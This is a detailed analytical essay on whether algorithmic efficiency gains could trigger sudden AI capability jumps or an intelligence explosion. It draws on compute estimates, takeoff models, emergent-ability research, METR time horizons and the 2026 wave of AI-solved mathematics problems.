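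Better sample efficiency lets a model learn tasks that have few examples, such as one company's accounting procedures or the repair of a rare machine, and it could let a model learn on the job as a new employee does. It doesn't by itself produce more copies of the model, and the known methods for learning from less data use so much extra compute that they would leave fewer chips for everything else.

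One discovery could still bring all three benefits. Under the scaling law, the best numbers of parameters and tokens both grow roughly with the square root of compute. If a new method is a hundred times as compute-efficient and keeps that balance, it needs a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data to match an old model.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer uses 10^27 FLOP for a 100-day training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about half that much. The chips would have to do 1.16 × 10^20 useful operations a second. An Nvidia H100 is rated at 1.979 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If the chips average 40 percent of that speed, the run needs about 146,000 H100s.

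Suppose also that the finished model uses 100 billion active parameters (those used to process each token). It then needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token. A copy that produces 50 tokens a second, or roughly 130,000 words an hour, needs 10^13 operations a second. Dividing the cluster's speed by this gives 11.6 million copies, if the chips do as much useful arithmetic per second as they did in training. At 10 percent of that rate, there would be 1.16 million.

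| | Training time on the same chips | Copies at full utilisation | Copies at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 days | 11.6 million | 1.16 million |
| Equally able model, a tenth of the size | 100 days | 116 million | 11.6 million |
| Hundredfold better training, used for a stronger model of the original size | 100 days | 11.6 million | 1.16 million |
| Hundredfold better training, used for an equally able model a tenth of the size | 1 day | 116 million | 11.6 million |

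In the third row, the developer gets a model that would have taken 10^29 FLOP to train with the old method. Effective compute has been growing about 15-fold a year, so a factor of 100 equals 20 months of growth at that rate. Forethought assumes that 10^29 FLOP is enough to train the first AI that matches top experts.

The example's 10^27 FLOP is unrealistically large for pretraining a model with 100 billion active parameters. It would cover about 1,700 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. Most of the compute would therefore have to go into reinforcement learning, or into a larger teacher that the developer then distilled. How the developer uses the compute doesn't affect the number of copies, which depends only on the chips and the size of the finished model.

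The example uses a tiny part of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total computing power in operation grows at the same rate, it will reach the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) imply 44 million by July, but they include some data centres that were still under construction.

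Forty million H100s is about 270 times the number in the example. They could run 3.2 billion copies of the original model at full utilisation, or 320 million at 10 percent. These numbers are rough, partly because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100s using their rated speeds.

### What slows the effect down

Forethought estimates that training a leading model takes about three months, but a more efficient method would shorten this delay. On the example's chips, the hundredfold method would match the old model after one day, gain the equivalent of ten months' progress after ten days, and reach its full gain after 100 days. A data centre with 700,000 H100s, about the size of the one Anthropic and Amazon have at New Carlisle, could finish the 100-day run in three weeks if the training divided well among that many chips.

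The developer would want to test the method first, since many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Tests with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would take about two and a half hours, one day and ten days on the same cluster. A radically new method would probably go wrong in new ways at each size, so the developer might need months of repeated tests. The developer would already have the chips for these tests. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

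Researchers disagree about how much these tests slow progress. Josephson considers them a serious limit, but Tom Davidson, who has written several of the main studies of AI takeoff, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. He adds that algorithms kept improving even though few runs worldwide were at the largest scale. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s can do about 5 × 10^22 operations in a week, which would have been enough to show an advantage like the transformer's. Both points suggest that a company with plenty of chips could confirm a large gain within weeks of having a working version.

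To produce each token, the chips running a trained model must do arithmetic and also read the model's parameters and a record of the text so far from memory. Many users can share one reading of the parameters, but each has a separate record, which grows with the context. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies this to Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so one reading takes almost a thousandth of a second. With 8,000-token prompts, memory speed is the limit until about 870 users share the rack, and arithmetic speed is the limit beyond that.

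Epoch AI compares this calculation with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5 and infers that real racks reach about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed. It then estimates how many tokens the world's 3.4 million Blackwell chips could produce with this model. Blackwell chips were Nvidia's latest type at the end of 2025 and made up about 40 percent of all AI computing power. Kimi K2.6 has about 32 billion active parameters, so by the method of the worked example these chips could run 2 billion copies at full utilisation.

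| Prompt length (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Copies at 50 tokens a second | Share of the 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 400 million | 20 percent |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 120 million | 6 percent |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 million | 0.5 percent |

A utilisation of 10 percent is a fair assumption for short and medium prompts, but far too high for agents that work with very long contexts. The estimate assumes that the model rereads its whole prompt before every 1,000 tokens of output. An agent that keeps its context in memory between steps avoids some of that rereading.

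Memory also limits how far a developer can trade copies for speed. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models how arithmetic, memory and the links between chips limit the speed of a single stream of text. Faster output costs more per token, so nobody could merge a million copies into one that runs a million times as fast. Newer hardware is easing these limits. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

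Most chips are already in use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that about half of its compute that year served users. A stronger model would need chips that now serve paying customers or other research. If OpenAI could serve the same customers with a model a tenth of the size, it would free the equivalent of almost 800,000 H100s, more than five times as many as the worked example uses.

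Customers might then ask for more tokens. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them has grown 3.4-fold. A company short of money might sell all the extra output, and the gain would then mainly lower prices. A company that cared most about staying ahead could use the freed chips for research.

### Could one gain lead to a series?

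Research is the one use of the extra chips that could lead to many further efficiency gains. If AI systems can improve AI, a better method lets the developer run more or better AI researchers, which may find the next method sooner. Davidson modelled this feedback loop in his 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which the blog Astral Codex Ten explains.

The model ranks AI systems by the effective compute used to train them. Davidson guesses that an AI able to do every job needs between 10 and a billion times as much as one able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, and most likely about 10,000 times as much. Effective compute grows as companies spend more and as chips and algorithms improve, and AI speeds up all of this as it takes over more of the work. His central forecast is that AI will take about three years to go from being able to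 do 20 percent of jobs to being able to do all of them, then another one to 12 months to reach superintelligence. If the compute gap between 20 percent and all jobs is 10,000-fold, a sudden hundredfold efficiency gain would cover half of it, measured in orders of magnitude.

The speed comes largely from the number of copies. Davidson supposes that 20,000 good researchers currently double software efficiency every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumes a doubling will be 100 times harder by the time AI can do all the work, so it will take 4 million researcher-years. In his example, a developer trains a human-level system for four months with 10^32 FLOP, then uses a tenth of the training chips to run 100 million copies. The copies finish the next doubling in about a month.

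The result is very sensitive to the number of copies. The 1.16 million copies in the worked example would need almost three and a half years to do 4 million researcher-years of work. The tenfold smaller model would allow ten times as many copies, which would need four months. A gain in parameter efficiency could turn slow feedback into very fast feedback, if each copy was as productive as a good researcher and the work divided perfectly among them.

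It wouldn't divide perfectly, and AI might not be able to do every part of it. Davidson represents such bottlenecks with a formula that economists use for tasks that depend on one another. In a simple version with his preferred setting, overall speed is

(½a^−0.5 + ½b^−0.5)^−2

where a is the speed of the tasks that AI can do and b the speed of the rest. If AI does its half 100 times as fast and the other half stays the same, the whole moves only 3.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would give a factor of 4. The limit disappears only when AI can do the remaining tasks as well, and it could return if progress had to wait for experiments on a fixed number of chips.

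Then there are diminishing returns, since researchers use up the easy ideas first. Let r be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If r is 1.2, one doubling of efficiency takes 78 percent more total research. But once it is complete, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the workforce has grown faster than the difficulty. In general, if AI does all the research and the number of researchers is proportional to efficiency, each doubling takes

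2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 by Davidson and Houlden, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and gives about even odds that the software loop is strong enough to accelerate without better or more numerous chips.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, would then take the following times:

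| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 1,500 years |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 14 years |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 months |

The estimate's range includes both an explosion and a near-standstill. An r of 0.6 is possible because some methods improve efficiency only as training runs grow, and the number of chips hardly changes during a purely software-driven acceleration. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) acknowledges that algorithms might improve half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r and could block the explosion. Gundlach and colleagues' results make this slowdown more plausible, since they trace most of the past efficiency gain to methods that depend on larger training runs.

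The fast rows also leave out the time needed to retrain models. If each model takes three months to train, developers could train only two in the six months that ten doublings take at r = 1.2. Each new model would include several doublings at once, unless the improvements came from fine-tuning, which takes less time. A smooth acceleration in research could therefore look like a series of jumps to outside observers.

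If software alone isn't enough, AI could still speed up chip design and eventually chip production. Forethought thinks this makes acceleration more likely, with a probability of about 75 percent if chip design is included and 90 percent if production is too. But new designs take many months to reach data centres, and new factories take years to build, so the result would be faster growth over years rather than a jump on existing hardware.

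### Data and the "paradigm tax"

The loop could also run short of data, which Forethought expects to slow an acceleration but not end it. It argues that more efficient software needs less data as well as less compute to reach the same ability, and that researchers can reuse data across experiments. Data quality is the harder problem. Developers currently improve it by filtering text, paying experts for demonstrations and building practice tasks from software that people wrote. Once models are better than the best experts, they have to produce better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or by setting problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

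Forethought's "paradigm tax" comes from the same dependence on people. Models learn AI research from millions of posts, tutorials and programs about transformers and other familiar methods. Suppose a company's AIs become able to make as much progress on their own as its human researchers could on their own, and then invent a replacement for the transformer. Nobody will have written tutorials about it, and the AIs could fall back below human level at using it because they still need far more examples than people do. Adding their paper about it to the training data wouldn't help much, since current models don't learn a technique from one paper. The AIs would have to write a large and varied set of examples, and models often learn less from such synthetic data than from human writing.

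Forethought argues that these handicaps lengthen every step by a similar proportion, so steps that were getting shorter would still get shorter. It would be surprised if the handicaps more than doubled the length of the explosion. A doubling would turn the table's six months into a year when r is 1.2. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that r is above 1, and the compute problem is the bigger threat to that assumption.

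People who worry about an algorithmic overhang have in mind the discovery of a learning algorithm unlike today's. The tax should be highest for such an algorithm, because the least would have been written about it. But if the algorithm learned from as few examples as a person does, a model trained with it might need only a few papers to learn how it works, which would offset the tax. A gain in compute efficiency alone would not have this effect.

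Sample efficiency also affects how quickly AI could spread from research into other jobs. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could wear cameras and record their screens, which would yield about 300 years of experience in four months. That would be more than enough for a learner as efficient as a person. A learner that needs 800 times as much data, the earlier guess for fine-tuning, would get the equivalent of less than five months of human experience from the same recordings. Companies may also refuse to share such recordings, because their private knowledge keeps competitors away. Forethought replies that AI developers could pay very well for this knowledge, or promise that an AI trained on a company's data will work only for that company. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

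### The need for practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research won't quickly lead to AI that is superhuman at everything, however good the algorithms get. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. In Reed's view, automated researchers in a data centre cut off from the world would improve their own test scores and mistake this for general ability.

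The argument's premise is that models now get good at what they can practise, and an engineer may spend a week building one practice environment to fix one observed failure. The internet contains programmers' actual work, in the form of code, but only descriptions of most other jobs and advice about them. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Even a learner that needs a thousandth of the data has nothing to learn from if no record of the relevant work exists.

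Reed argues that simulations don't solve this because the AIs can't tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar job is any good. Even in programming, where checking is fairly easy, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs. Some of the information also doesn't exist yet, because nobody knows how customers, voters or an enemy will respond to something new until it happens. Reed also argues that isolated researchers couldn't perfect a general algorithm for learning on the job, because they would need a realistic variety of jobs to find out which algorithm was best.

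Forethought takes the opposite view on that last point. It agrees that trained networks transfer poorly between tasks but thinks learning algorithms transfer well. AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, and the transformer, designed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning did not evolve for physics or accounting, yet people learn both. Developers could perfect an algorithm on programming and mathematics, try it on unfamiliar video games and old government computer systems, and then check it on a few real jobs.

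The transformer's history supports Forethought here, though each new use still needed large amounts of data from its own field. Reed's argument is stronger against instant mastery. Even an excellent learner needs time on a job to become good at it, and nobody can rush a clinical trial or an election. Developers do get feedback from real use, however. OpenAI serves about a billion users, so it constantly gets evidence of where its models fail, although many business customers buy AI on condition that the developer won't train on their data.

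Some dangerous skills need little of the practice Reed describes, because the task itself is done on a computer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, worked out attacks on six recent versions of Firefox from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. The model had no human help, and each attack cost about $1,000. A model can practise hacking, programming and much of AI research inside a data centre, so these abilities could jump even if Reed is right about running companies or curing Alzheimer's disease.

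### Could one developer jump alone?

Rivals currently catch up within months. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index when it was released, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

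Some of these followers have much less hardware. Josephson notes that DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 31 million hours on more powerful chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. Moonshot had far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic when it made Kimi K3, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models. It succeeded by doing familiar work well, including work on data, architecture and training tasks.

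The four-month gap is therefore limited evidence, because it measures how fast companies catch up when everyone knows roughly what to do. A radically new algorithm might take longer to copy if its inventors kept it secret. If the developer released the new model, rivals could train on its answers and gain some of its ability without learning the method. On the other hand, researchers change jobs, and just knowing that a hundredfold gain is possible would help rivals decide where to spend their money.

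A secret efficiency gain would most benefit a company that already had many chips. OpenAI used about 11 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If it alone had found a hundredfold gain and applied it to all its work, it would have had 12 times as much effective compute as everyone else combined. A start-up with 10,000 H100s and the same method would have had the equivalent of a million H100s, about as much as Meta's main AI laboratory was using. The country where the gain was found would matter for the same reason, since 72 percent of AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

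A short lead would also matter more if progress were accelerating. At the recent pace, four months of progress multiplies a company's effective compute by about 2.5. If r were 1.2 and the first doubling took a month, a company with a four-month lead would complete five doublings, a 32-fold increase, before a rival with the same number of chips completed its first.

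## Do capability trends show sudden jumps?

Broad measures of AI ability have risen fairly steadily. The rise sped up around 2024, but no single model has put them years ahead of the earlier trend. Success on a particular kind of task is less steady and can go from rare to common within a year or two. This happened in research mathematics in 2026, when more of the leading open problems were solved in six months than in the previous 34 years.

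### How steady progress produces sudden success

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, completes the task with probability p^50. Raising p from 90 to 99 percent raises its success rate from about 0.5 percent to about 61 percent.

Now suppose developers halve the error rate every year, which is perfectly steady progress:

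| Year | Errors per 100 steps | Success on the 50-step task | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 1 | 5 | 8% | 14 steps |
| 2 | 2.5 | 28% | 27 steps |
| 3 | 1.25 | 53% | 55 steps |
| 4 | 0.6 | 73% | 111 steps |

The model's success rate on the 50-step task barely rises in the first year, then climbs 45 percentage points over the next two, even though the length of task it can handle doubles every year. Real models can do better than this formula implies because they notice and correct some of their mistakes.

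Loss hides such changes because it is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand determines whether a calculation comes out right, and better training raises the probability of the correct token there from 10 to 90 percent. The model now usually gets the calculation right, but its loss falls by only 0.0022 (ln 9 divided by 1,000), less than a tenth of the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

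### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on arithmetic such as three-digit addition until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23 FLOP. Dangerous abilities could presumably appear this way too.

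Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that most of the suddenness came from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. When the researchers scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made ordinary image networks appear to have emergent abilities by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

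This explains the shape of many curves, but an all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, and a cyberattack that fails at the last step doesn't gain access.

Later work found that some thresholds remain even when tests are scored continuously rather than as simply right or wrong. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss did about equally well on tests, whatever their size. On several tests, including MMLU and school mathematics, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below about 2.2, a figure that applies only to their data and tokenizer. This held even with continuous scores. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small models from different random starting values. Some copies learned a skill well and others hardly at all. The share that learned it rose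 gradually with size, so a researcher who trained only one model of each size could easily see a jump.

Researchers can also predict some thresholds. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success rate on part of the HumanEval programming test from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley showed in 2024 that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models succeed at it, and used this to forecast when models with up to four times as much compute would start to succeed. The compute used in the largest training runs grows more than fourfold a year, so the method gives a fairly short warning.

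These results assume that effective compute grows gradually. Under the corrected scaling law, a hundredfold algorithmic gain would lower the loss of a model like Chinchilla by about 0.09, three times the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Every ability with a threshold in that range would appear in a single generation of models, and forecasts based on training runs that used the old method might not apply.

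### Grokking

A jump can happen within one training run, as in grokking, where a network switches late from memorised answers to a general method. In 2022, OpenAI researchers described a small network that learned its training examples in under a thousand steps but needed almost a million to get new ones right. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. They found that the general method had developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. The test score rose sharply only later, when training removed the memorised answers.

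A developer who inspected the network or tested unfinished versions of it could therefore have some warning, while someone who saw only finished models would have none. It is unclear how far grokking in small networks resembles anything that happens when a company trains a large language model on varied text.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and published the results in 2020. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled, and counted anything over 10 years as substantial and anything over 100 as large.

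Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found ten events that clearly caused a jump equal to more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate in at least one measure, and 53 that caused smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nonstop transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons, and a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. Jumps must be rarer in technology as a whole than in this sample, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends after somebody suggested that they contained a jump.

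Some of the ten jumps are poor comparisons for an algorithmic overhang. The Great Eastern of 1858 was a jump in ship size because its owners built a ship much bigger than the market could use, and nobody launched a longer one until 1899. Nuclear weapons are a closer match because they relied on a physical process that earlier explosives didn't use, and released several thousand times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. But the first bombs were so expensive that they weren't clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion of a given size.

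Superconductors are perhaps the best comparison. The record temperature for superconductivity had stood at 23 degrees above absolute zero since 1973. In 1986 two physicists found a different class of material that superconducted at about 35 degrees, and other researchers then found a related one that worked at 93. A weaker version came first, as Greenblatt expects for a brain-like algorithm, but the whole advance took only about a year.

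People who expect a sudden takeoff also object to arguments from smooth trends on the grounds that a technology can develop smoothly and still have sudden effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but still useless. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but nothing close to a space programme. The usual reply is that evolution wasn't selecting for space programmes, whereas AI companies try to sell every ability as soon as it is worth anything. That is a good reason to expect useful weaker versions of most abilities to appear first. It is less convincing for abilities that companies don't sell or test, or that are useless until they work almost perfectly.

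### Time horizons

A closely watched trend in AI comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models' capabilities. METR estimates how long human experts take to complete software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in expert working time, that it completes in about half of its attempts. This measure resembles the last column of the 50-step table, so if progress is steady, the time horizon should double at regular intervals.

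Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These correspond to yearly growth by factors of 3.3, 3.9 and 6.5. He had thought developers might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, because they were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and finishing training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there were no very large jumps.

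The biggest apparent step since then came in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast a few weeks earlier that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but now thought that forecast was much too low.

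Going from five hours to 12 is 1.26 doublings, which would take five and a half months at the 2025 pace and almost nine at the historical pace. Opus 4.6 was therefore three to six months ahead of schedule, well short of a jump of several years. It may not have been ahead at all, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and often had to guess how long they would take a person.

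An interval that wide covers 16 months of progress at the 2025 pace, so a one-year jump could have gone undetected. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". In 2025, the absence of a visible jump in time horizons was fairly good evidence that none had occurred, but it is weaker evidence now.

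### Did reasoning training cause a jump?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. On any one benchmark, a steady rise in C first produces very low scores, then a steep climb, then a levelling off near 100 percent. Fitting many benchmarks of different difficulty together recovers the steadier rise underneath.

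In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year since then. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, released about 14 months later, scores 150. After two years at the faster rate, the best models were about 14 points above the old trend, which is nearly two years of progress at the old rate. But they gained those points gradually, so the trend became steeper without a sudden jump.

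The most likely cause is reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the slope changed five months before that, but the exact date is hard to determine from noisy data.

On some tests, the new method did cause a jump. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and o1, released only months later, solved 74 percent with a single attempt at each. Mathematics problems have many steps and one right answer, so avoiding and catching errors makes the most difference on tasks like these. The gains were much smaller in writing, where long reasoning had less to fix.

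Reasoning models may have had part of their ability before their reasoning training. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University let models attempt each problem up to hundreds of times. Models with reasoning training did better than the original models when given one attempt, but the original models solved more problems at least once when given enough attempts. In those experiments the training had mainly made good answers more likely, so some researchers describe the arrival of reasoning models as the release of an elicitation overhang. Later and much longer training may have added new abilities.

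Reasoning training is the closest recent match to the kind of discovery described in the overhang argument. It applied known methods in a new way, ran on existing chips, and by one estimate was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute. Even so, it changed the slope of the broad index rather than causing a sudden jump. One reason is that o1 was an early version, and developers then spent two years scaling up the same kind of training. This fits the expectation that a weaker version comes first.

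### Trends inside AI companies

Benchmarks contain tidy tasks with automatic grading, so a jump in benchmark scores might not reach real work, or the other way round. OpenAI has begun to publish estimates of how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for tasks of two lengths:

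| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and on the longer ones it nearly tripled. To compare this with METR's trend, suppose that success falls along an S-shaped curve each time a task doubles in length. Fitting that curve to the two bands gives rough time horizons at different levels of reliability:

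| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 hours | 18 hours | 5.3 times |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The task length at which the agents succeeded half the time doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate for 2024 and 2025. The length they could complete occasionally grew much faster, while the length they could complete reliably barely changed. These estimates rest on two data points per month, and any outside the range of 2 to 8 hours are extrapolations. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures don't isolate a change in ability. If researchers gave the agents harder work as they came to trust them, the agents improved more than the figures show.

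The difference between rare and reliable success may explain a dispute about whether AI is progressing as fast as forecasters believe. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80 percent success. Extrapolating METR's trend with the help of the ECI gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

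Naam is right that benchmark horizons don't transfer to ordinary research work, but an 80 percent threshold exaggerates the gap. If 15 percent of real tasks are impossible because the request is unclear or the agent lacks access to something, an agent has to complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. The horizon at a 50 percent threshold is less sensitive to this and has been growing at about the usual rate.

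In July 2026 METR tried out a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent improves something by as much as people would for the same money. The agent does better than people below that budget and worse above it. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, where it estimates that each 1 percent improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final versions of the speedrun. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

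After METR had spent more than $10,000, the horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, an amount that would let people make the training run roughly 1.2 percent faster. The difference between zero and $3,000 is not clear evidence of a jump, because a model gets a zero whether it just missed a real improvement or never came close. Speedrun records are also hard to improve after two years of work by experts. The result mainly shows that agents in mid-2026 could do a little of this research by themselves.

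Progress at the companies may nonetheless be accelerating. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimates Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and they now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to Naam, Anthropic had METR remove the strongest evidence from its report.

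A doubling of speed would steepen the trend again, even without a new learning algorithm. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicted that research overall would probably speed up less than the company's own measures, such as the amount of code written, because research has many other bottlenecks.

### Mathematics in 2026

The strongest evidence for a jump comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts solutions to the top 100. It found 32 solutions in the six months to early December 2026. The previous record for a whole year was four, and the total for 1992 to 2025 was fewer than 32. At that earlier rate, 32 solutions would have taken more than three decades. This makes the increase a substantial jump by AI Impacts' standard, although it was spread over six months and many separate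 results.

On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics, so the progress wasn't limited to a few famous problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the papers give full solutions and another 27 percent settle special cases. One paper proves that the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a quarter of the strip where they were still possible. Six weeks later, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled the whole question.

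One possible explanation is a trick that happens to suit open problems. Computers are good at searching for counterexamples, and a single counterexample can settle a famous conjecture. But only 21 percent of the problems in OpenAI's release fell to counterexamples. djbinder found a similar share, a fifth, among AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter for human results over the previous decade. An enormous search can't explain most of the release either. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. (The paper on the zeta function was an exception.)

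The alternative is that a steadily improving ability crossed a threshold. Every problem on a list of open problems is one that people have failed to solve. An AI system that is almost as good as the best mathematicians will therefore solve hardly any of them, however quickly it is improving, and one that is slightly better may solve many. To see what happened before the threshold, one needs tests that also include easier problems:

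| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind's systems solve four of six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, after people translate them, in up to several days |
| July 2025 | Several models solve five of six, Google's within the 4.5-hour limit |
| End of 2025 | Models solve problems written to need top human experts |
| July 2026 | A Claude model resolves the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939 |
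| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra solves ten open problems for about $2,000 in total |
| October 2026 | OpenAI releases papers on 372 problems |
| November 2026 | Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis |

Live Science reported the Olympiad results, and Fortune (2026) describes the Jacobian conjecture result as the latest in a series of breakthroughs since mid-2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) also puts the tipping point in the summer of 2025, a year before most of djbinder's 32 solutions. People who looked at the right tests could see the threshold coming. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, which introduced a benchmark of open problems, predicted that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved, because it had gone from struggling with school mathematics in mid-2024 to solving expert problems by the end of 2025.

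The backlog of open problems made the crossing more dramatic. Mathematicians had accumulated these problems for decades, and OpenAI could give about 4,000 of them to the same model, which fully solved about 6 percent. Such a backlog works rather like an overhang, because a small improvement in the model produces many solutions at once. The rate of solutions should fall once the easier problems are gone, unless the models keep improving. At a rate of 32 every six months, models would solve the rest of the top 100 in just over another year.

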